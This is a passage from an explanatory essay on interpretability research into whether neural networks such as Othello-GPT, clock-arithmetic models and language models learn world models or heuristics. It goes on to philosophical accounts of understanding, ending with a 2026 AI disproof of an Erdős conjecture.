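Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically. For each neuron, they built a decision tree that predicts its activity from at most four yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move. In one layer, the trees predicted 913 of 2,048 neurons well (R² above 0.7). Under one typical rule, a neuron is active when a certain square is empty, the next square on the diagonal holds an opponent's disc, and the one after that holds the player's own, which makes a move to the empty square legal.

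They then set the neurons for one such pattern to zero. A move lost more than 90% of its probability in 34% of cases where only that pattern made it legal, but in only 8% of cases where a different pattern did. Both figures exclude squares near the centre, where the effect was less specific. The neurons therefore do roughly what their rules describe. But in about two-thirds of the first group of cases, the move kept at least a tenth of its original probability, so the network must have had other ways of detecting that it was legal.

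The network also uses shortcuts. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, it often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where its representation of the board becomes completely correct. They suggest that simple cues are enough once most squares are full, because nearly every empty square is then a legal move. The network still used its board representation late in the game, since altering it changed the predictions as expected, with 0.11 errors on average.

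These methods work very well but not perfectly. Cao and colleagues added up the probability the network gives to all illegal moves, instead of checking only its top choice, and found that the total rises during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58.

### Addition on a clock face

Clock arithmetic has several simple procedures that researchers can compare a network with, whereas nobody had one for Othello. On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 6 = 2, and a small network can learn this kind of addition from examples. In 2023 Neel Nanda and other researchers analyzed such a network and found that it uses trigonometry.

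The network represents each number as a point on a circle, given by its cosine and sine. It then combines the two points by multiplication, as in the identity

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

Adding the angles of two numbers gives the angle of their sum. On a clock, 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. These add up to 420 degrees, which is 60 degrees past a full turn, where the 2 is. The network does this on several circles, each with a different angle between consecutive numbers, and gives the highest score to the answer that fits them all.

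*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong and colleagues, 2023) showed that similar networks, trained on the same task, can add by a different method. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) sets out the steps. The network averages the two points instead of multiplying. The midpoint between 8 and 6 lies in the direction of 7, and doubling that angle gives 14, which is 2 on the clock.

Averaging has a weakness. The midpoint between 3 and 9 is the centre of the clock, which has no direction. In general, the score that the network gives an answer c is

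|cos((a − b)/2)| × cos(a + b − c)

where a, b and c are now angles. The first factor is 0.87 for 8 and 6 but 0 for 3 and 9. The multiplication method has no such factor. An averaging network can still be accurate, because two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle needn't be on another.

The method a network learns depends on details such as its width and how strongly it uses attention, and can change abruptly as these details vary. Some networks run several imperfect copies of the averaging method at once. As with the sorting networks, perfect answers aren't enough to tell which method a network uses.

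Whether these are two algorithms depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both kinds of network carry out the same procedure at a more abstract level. Each group of neurons favours a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, such as every fourth number, and the spacing differs between groups. The correct answer is the one that all the groups favour. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) similarly concludes that the networks tend to arrange their outputs in the same shape, although their intermediate layers differ. Predicting how confident a network will be about 3 + 9 still requires knowing which kind of network it is.

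General language models may use a version of the clock method for ordinary addition. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, a shape that circles while it climbs, and they tested their account by intervening on the models. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) seemed to reach the opposite conclusion, that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". Its evidence includes neurons that respond when the answer falls in a certain range or matches a certain digit pattern. The two accounts could both be right. A neuron that responds to one stretch of a helix would look like a rule about a range of numbers to anyone who examined it alone, and Kantamneni and Tegmark described individual neurons in terms of the helix.

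### Beliefs about a hidden state

Othello and clock arithmetic have fixed rules, so the input determines the board or the sum exactly. In most processes, the observations don't fully determine the underlying state. A hidden Markov process moves between unobserved states and emits symbols with probabilities that depend on the current state. An ideal predictor tracks a *belief state*, which is the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far.

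The machine that writes 0 for heads and 11 for tails is a simple example. An observer who starts watching at a random moment should assign probability 2/3 to the machine having finished a toss and 1/3 to its being halfway through writing 11. After a 1, both probabilities become 1/2. After a second 1, they return to 2/3 and 1/3. After a 0, the observer is certain that the machine has finished a toss.

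With three hidden states, every belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) chose a process whose possible beliefs form a fractal in this triangle. They trained a small transformer to predict the symbols, then fitted a linear function from its 64-dimensional activity to the beliefs. The function's outputs formed the fractal, even for inputs not used in the fitting. The fractal emerged gradually as the transformer trained. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs before fitting, all the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

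Another process repeats a cycle of two random bits and a third bit that is 1 only if the first two differ. An observer can have 36 different beliefs about its current state, many of which give the same probabilities for the next bit. A network trained to predict one bit at a time still kept those beliefs distinct. Distances between beliefs in the network's activity closely matched the distances between the true beliefs (R² of 0.95) and matched differences in next-bit predictions much less well (0.31). One would expect this from the theory of causal states. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports the same geometry in recurrent networks, which have a different design.

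*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six open language models that had trained on ordinary data rather than on the processes being tested. The researchers gave each model sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov processes, 30 of which they had designed for the study. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters. After that, linear probes recovered the belief states with R² values that peaked between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and process. When the researchers replaced the belief state in a model's activity with a different one, the model's predictions shifted to match it. Inserting a random belief state did not have this effect.

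The high R² values overstate the result somewhat. For most of the processes shown in detail, probes did surprisingly well even when the letters were independent of each other and there was nothing to track. The activity contains a record of recent letters, and a probe can calculate much of the belief from that. The beliefs were usually easier to recover when the letters really came from the process, but by a smaller margin than the R² values suggest. For a typical process, one of the larger models predicted only about as well as a method that uses the last three to five letters. Balcells and colleagues couldn't establish whether the models use the parts of a belief that matter only for later letters.

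Moving from strings of letters to prose is difficult because nobody knows the hidden states behind real text. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, got around this by adding a hidden variable to generated text. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while the variable slightly pushed its activity in one of eight directions. The eight states formed a ring, and the variable could move only to a neighbouring state. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer on the documents alone. A probe identified the current state 58% of the time, compared with about 12% for guessing and 76% for an ideal observer who knew exactly how the text was made.

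Most of this success didn't require learning the ring. A second network, trained on text in which the variable could jump to any state, reached 52% on the same documents. To see how the first network arranged the eight states, Jerpelea therefore averaged its activity over the text written in each state. The averages formed a ring in the right order, but this was misleading because traces of the previous state, which was always a neighbour, had pulled each average toward the states next to it. When Jerpelea used only text from before the first change of state, the ring disappeared from the main view. A weaker ring remained elsewhere in the activity, and the true order fitted it better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders for eight states on a ring.

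These experiments are good evidence of state recovery, but probing for an observer's beliefs can't show which of several observationally equivalent processes produced the symbols.

### Places, dates and plausible events

Large language models deal with many subjects, so researchers usually look for one kind of information at a time. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that linear probes could recover locations and dates from a language model's activity. Li and colleagues point out in their later paper on world models that word counts already contain a rough map of places. However, the language model that Barenholtz tested located places much more precisely.

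Researchers at Brown University reported in 2026 that directions inside language models separate improbable events from impossible ones with about 85% accuracy. For instance, a letter that takes forty years to arrive is improbable, while one that arrives before it is written is impossible. Both are rare in text, so a model that recorded only frequency would have trouble telling them apart. The accuracy figure alone doesn't rule out that the directions respond to odd combinations of words. The most useful test would be on impossible events described in ordinary language.

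For some concepts, researchers have also altered the activity. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe Anthropic's 2024 work on its model Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a network's activity as a combination of a few directions from a very large set. One direction became strongly active only for the Golden Gate Bridge, whether it was described in English, described in another language, or shown in a picture. When the researchers fixed this direction at ten times its usual maximum, Claude wrote that it was the bridge. The direction clearly affects what the model writes, but a test at such an extreme setting gives little evidence of what it does at normal strength.

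### World model or heuristics

People who think networks learn models of the world can point to the internal representations of boards that researchers edit, of beliefs arranged in a triangle and of numbers on a circle. They can also cite *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, in which Jenner, Kapur and colleagues report that the chess network Leela represents its best future moves internally, and that in some positions its choice of move depends on those representations. People who think networks rely on heuristics, rules of thumb that often work, can point to the neuron for A4, the late-game shortcuts and the arithmetic neurons.

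These readings conflict less than they seem to, because "world model" mostly describes what information the network's activity contains, while "heuristics" mostly describes how the network calculates or uses that information. Othello-GPT appears to represent the board accurately and to compute that representation with many local rules. Beckmann and Queloz argue that language models, too, combine sophisticated mechanisms with crude ones, sometimes on the same task.

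The readings do conflict over whether the network learned a mechanism in the strongest sense, as a transferable law. The rule for capturing discs is the same everywhere on the board. A network that had learned it in general form could apply it to a line of squares where the training games contained no captures, while a network with a separate rule for each line could not. Removing a quarter of the games from training didn't test this, because the remaining games contained captures along all the same lines. Withholding every capture along one line would be a better test. Othello has few enough lines for a network to learn a separate rule for each, but ordinary text contains too many situations to list, so a language model with only local rules would eventually lack one it needed.

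Finding out which rules a large model has learned may take a long time. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proven difficult. The company's interpretability team, which studies how its models work internally, was turning to safety work that could produce useful results within 18 months. The team had made more progress with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though the team doesn't think they are reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

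## Whether having the mechanism amounts to understanding

Suppose researchers found the general rule for capturing discs inside an Othello network, showing that the network had learned the mechanism in the strongest sense. Some philosophers would say that it understood Othello, while others would say that understanding requires something more. At least one psychologist doubts that even people understand things through inner models.

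Understanding comes in degrees. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, gives the example of a child who says that the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth going around. In a classroom this counts as understanding why the Earth orbits the Sun, but in an astrophysics seminar it doesn't, even though the child's knowledge is the same. Saying that a network does or doesn't understand a process therefore means little without specifying the standard.

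### Dominoes, proofs and Bohr's atom

Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi argue in *Beyond World Models* that a system could track the right states and have the right rules for how they change, yet not understand what it was tracking. They leave open whether AI systems might understand in some other way.

One of their cases comes from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who imagined a computer made of dominoes, each on a spring that stands it up again shortly after it falls. Chains of dominoes carry signals that split, join and run in loops. To find out whether 641 is prime, someone lays 641 dominoes in an input chain and tips the first. The machine then tries possible divisors. One chain falls if it finds a divisor, and a different chain falls if it finds none.

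Someone might ask why a particular domino in the divisor chain never falls. A model that tracks every domino can show that its neighbours never fell, nor did theirs, and so on back to the start. It can also predict what would have happened if somebody had knocked over any other domino by hand. But the best answer is that 641 is prime. Anyone who realizes that the machine tests for primality can predict the result by trying the nine primes up to 23, none of which divides 641, and can make the same prediction for a machine that runs the same test with marbles.

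An obvious reply is to count "641 is prime" as one of the states. Gupta and Pruthi answer that a defender of world models could then repair any failure by adding whatever was missing, and the theory would no longer rule anything out. This is a fair objection to the general claim that understanding consists in having a world model, but it has much less force against a claim about a particular network. Such a claim could easily fail a test in which researchers decide in advance to look for primality inside a network that predicts the dominoes, alter what they find, and see whether the prediction for the divisor chain changes.

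Another case concerns proofs. The mathematician Henri Poincaré observed that most people who have checked every step of a proof are still not satisfied. They want to know why the steps come in that order, and until they do, the steps seem "engendered by caprice". Gupta and Pruthi's most striking example is a one-sentence proof that Don Zagier published in 1990. It shows that every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares, as 13 is 9 + 4. Zagier considers all the triples of positive whole numbers x, y and z for which

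x² + 4yz = p

For p = 13, the triples (x, y, z) are (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1). Swapping y and z turns the first two into each other and leaves (3, 1, 1) unchanged. Any triple the swap leaves unchanged has y = z, so p = x² + 4yz becomes p = x² + (2y)², which here is 9 + 4. If the number of triples is odd, the swap must leave at least one unchanged. To prove that the number is always odd, Zagier uses a second, much stranger rule for pairing the triples, which leaves exactly one unpaired. A careful student can check that this rule works, but nothing in the proof shows where it came from.

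The philosopher Jeremy Avigad has listed abilities that show someone understands a proof, such as picking out the key step, explaining why a step was a natural one to try, and outlining the strategy. A system that only moved from one valid step to the next would have none of them. Testing for these abilities is sensible, but new proofs would be better for this than famous ones, because a chatbot could pass on a famous proof by repeating what mathematicians have written about it.

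Gupta and Pruthi's last case is Niels Bohr's theory of 1913, in which electrons circle the nucleus only in certain orbits and give off light when they jump inward. The philosopher Karl Popper held that someone who can picture this doesn't understand the theory unless they also know what Bohr wanted to explain. Bohr's problem was that heated elements give off light only at sharply defined frequencies, whereas older physics predicted a continuous range. Fixed orbits account for this because each jump releases a fixed amount of energy, and therefore light of a single frequency.

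I find no reason in this case to deny that a simulator understands atoms.

Understanding Bohr's theory, which is an answer to a problem people had, is different from understanding a hydrogen atom. A student who had never heard of the puzzle about frequencies that the theory addressed could still understand a good deal about how atoms behave, as far as the theory was right.

### Understanding as compression

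Somebody who realizes that the dominoes are testing for primes can answer a great many questions about them from a very short description. *Understanding as Compression* (Wilkenfeld, 2019) defines understanding in these terms, so that one person understands something better than another to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from a smaller accurate representation. Wilkenfeld recalls a fellow student who memorized an entire proof about a system of logic before an exam and would have been lost if he had forgotten even a trivial step in the middle. A seasoned logician would instead remember the strategy and a few rules, and work out the rest.

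Wilkenfeld accepts an awkward consequence of this definition. Suppose 22 measurements follow a simple curve with one bend, plus random errors. A wiggly curve that follows the errors may take less space to store than the simple curve and a list of 22 errors. If it is shorter, the definition implies that someone who wanted to understand only those measurements would do better with the wiggly curve. The simple curve gives more understanding of the wider world because it predicts new measurements better.

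Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, think that compression and understanding are closely connected but not the same. Kepler found a pattern in the sky that let him compress two decades of Tycho Brahe's observations into three laws. A stenographer could also shorten Brahe's catalogue, by abbreviating its recurring terms, without learning anything about planets. Queloz and Beckmann take understanding something to mean having a mental model of how its parts are connected. Such a model makes the thing more predictable, so it takes fewer bits to record.

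The stenographer example is a serious problem for anyone who infers understanding from a low loss. A language model's loss measures how well it compresses text, and the model can compress text by using patterns in grammar and stock phrases as well as patterns in the things people were writing about. The loss doesn't show how much each kind of pattern contributed.

Queloz and Beckmann also explain why a network's understanding, if it has any, might be of little use to people. They describe learning as an attempt to minimize

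bits to describe the data, given the model + λ × bits to describe the model

where λ sets how much simplicity matters. As an invented example, suppose a short theory takes 1,000 bits and leaves 50,000 bits of detail to record, while a sprawling one takes 40,000 bits and leaves 5,000. With λ = 1 the totals are 51,000 and 45,000, so the sprawling theory is better. With λ = 2 they are 52,000 and 85,000, and the short one is. People have good reasons to favour short theories, since they have to remember them, show others that they understand them, and teach them. Training for accurate prediction alone involves none of these pressures. Queloz and Beckmann expect it to produce "opaque understanding", which predicts well but is too complicated to pass on.

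### Grades of mechanism

In an earlier paper, Beckmann and Queloz matched three grades of understanding to mechanisms that researchers have found in networks. A network with *conceptual understanding* connects different signs of the same thing. For example, one direction in a model's activity responds to eyes whether they are described in one of several languages, typed as the colon in a smiley or drawn by a line of code. A network with *state-of-the-world understanding* joins concepts into facts, such as that the Golden Gate Bridge is in San Francisco, or tracks a changing situation, as Othello-GPT does. A network with *principled understanding* replaces separate facts with a rule that generates them.

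Their best example of the highest grade is a network that learned to add on a clock face with 113 hours. At first it got the sums in its training set right and did badly on all others, as if it had memorized a table. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on new sums rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers switched off different parts of the network at various stages of training and found that the general method had formed before the jump, which came as the network lost its memorized answers. This happened only when training also penalized large weights, which discouraged storing every answer separately. By Wilkenfeld's standard, the network went from the memorizing student's position to something like the logician's.

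Poincaré would have asked for more, because nothing in the network represents why adding angles is a good way to do the task. Beckmann and Queloz assume that understanding is a grasp of connections. The evidence from inside networks is strong for anyone who accepts that assumption, but it can't persuade someone who thinks that understanding a method includes being able to explain why to use it.

None of the three grades explicitly requires correct answers about interventions, either. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) proposes a similarly undemanding standard. A system understands a property of a target if it contains an adequate model that tracks the property without memorizing it, stable links connect the model to the target, and the system can derive predictions from the model. A network trained on pairs from process A could meet this standard even if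 its model had cause and effect reversed. Freeborn deliberately leaves causes out and suggests that a stronger, causal kind of understanding would require them.

Language models also mix good mechanisms with poor ones. To add 36 and 59, one Claude model combined a rough estimate that the sum was near 92 with separate calculations of its final digits. Beckmann and Queloz also describe models that contain a circuit for judging whether an argument is logically valid. These models were still less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises were absurd, because mechanisms that respond to content outweighed the circuit. In another experiment, researchers removed from a model the components that matter for only a few inputs. The model lost much of its ability to recite text and answer questions from memory, but its logical reasoning mostly survived.

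Freeborn calls the typical result *fractured understanding*, in which a system has many pieces of knowledge, each reliable in a limited range of cases, instead of a few general principles. This would explain why some people infer from a network's successes that it understands, while others infer from its failures that it doesn't. It also means that a correct answer is weaker evidence of understanding from a network than from a person, who can't store nearly as many shortcuts.

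### Whether people need an inner model

Most of this debate assumes that people have inner models of the world. Barenholtz, the psychologist who measured the geography in word vectors, denies this in *LLMs show that perception doesn’t reveal reality*, arguing that the brain's purpose is to produce useful behaviour. If the senses supply enough information to reconstruct the world, the brain could act on that information directly, without first building a model. How far away a door looks would then be a cue for moving through it rather than a measurement in an inner picture. Barenholtz thinks language models work similarly, producing each word from the ones before it without storing any facts.

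The argument is most plausible for things in plain view, since a person walking toward a door can keep looking at it, but it is much weaker for things out of sight. Othello-GPT never receives a picture of the board, so it has to work out where the discs are from the moves, and changing its internal representation of the board changes the moves it predicts. The claim that language models store no facts also fits badly with experiments that trace the recall of facts to particular layers. Barenholtz could reply that these layers contain only dispositions to produce certain words, but then the disagreement is largely about the definition of "model". If Barenholtz is right about people, sceptics about AI could no longer use a network's lack of a world model to show that it understands less than we do.

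### Understanding the world by using a model

Scientists may care less about whether a network understands something than about whether it helps them understand it. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, an opinion piece, is pessimistic about this. AlphaFold predicts the structures of proteins very well but gives people no explanation to reason with. By contrast, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's equations for the nerve impulse have only four variables and describe a process that is easy to follow, in which sodium rushes into the cell and potassium flows out more slowly. If neuroscientists replaced such theories with a huge network, they would understand the network no better than they understand the brain.

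In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that the main obstacle to understanding is a lack of evidence for the link between a model and its target, rather than the model's complexity or opacity. One example is a network that recognizes skin cancer in photographs. Nobody can follow its calculations, but medical research had already connected the appearance of moles with the disease, so doctors can learn something from the network's success.

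Sullivan is right that transparency isn't enough. A regression of X on Y is easy to read, but for data from process A it gives the wrong idea of what X depends on. An experiment would correct that mistake in a way that studying the equation more closely would not. But opacity can also hide a model's reliance on the wrong feature. Research on moles doesn't establish that this particular network bases its output on the mole. It might be responding to a ruler that doctors tend to place beside suspicious moles, and finding that out may require examining the network's internals.

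### What the achievements of 2026 add

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid of 100 by 100 points, 19,800 pairs are one step apart. If the unit is √65 steps instead, 72,144 pairs are one unit apart, because 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways (64 + 1 and 49 + 16), which gives each point neighbours at that distance in many directions. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than such grids, and that for any ε above zero the number of pairs would stay below n^(1+ε) once n was large enough. Nine outside mathematicians verified the model's disproof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

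This result is strong evidence against the claim that such systems only recombine surface patterns. An octopus that had learned only which messages tend to follow which could not have produced it, because the question had been open for 80 years, so there was no answer to copy, and an argument that merely sounded like mathematics would have failed when checked.

The result is weaker evidence for Sutskever's claim that predicting text well requires understanding what lies behind it. Developers train the leading models by reinforcement learning as well as by text prediction, and mathematics suits reinforcement learning because they can often check whether an answer is right. People have also written down the rules of mathematics, so the model didn't have to infer a hidden process from its effects, which is the hard part of most sciences. A system could be very good at deriving consequences from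 stated rules and still have no way to tell process A from process B.

Whether the model understood its own proof in Poincaré's sense is a separate question. Random steps would almost never produce a long proof, so something in the system must have favoured promising steps, which is part of what Poincaré required. Mathematicians could test for the rest by asking the model which step was crucial, why it was worth trying, and whether the same idea would work on a related problem. If the proof is new, the model could not have found the answers in anyone's commentary.

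Success in mathematics doesn't guarantee success in less tidy work. Freeborn notes that the best models can outperform people on some difficult tasks and fail badly on others that people find comparatively easy.

If a model wrote a research report and couldn't pick out the key findings, that would reveal more about its understanding than a slip in arithmetic would, since picking out the key step is one of Avigad's signs that someone understands a proof. But writing a good report also requires persistence and a sense of what its readers want, and a new employee who understood the subject might write a poor one for lack of either.
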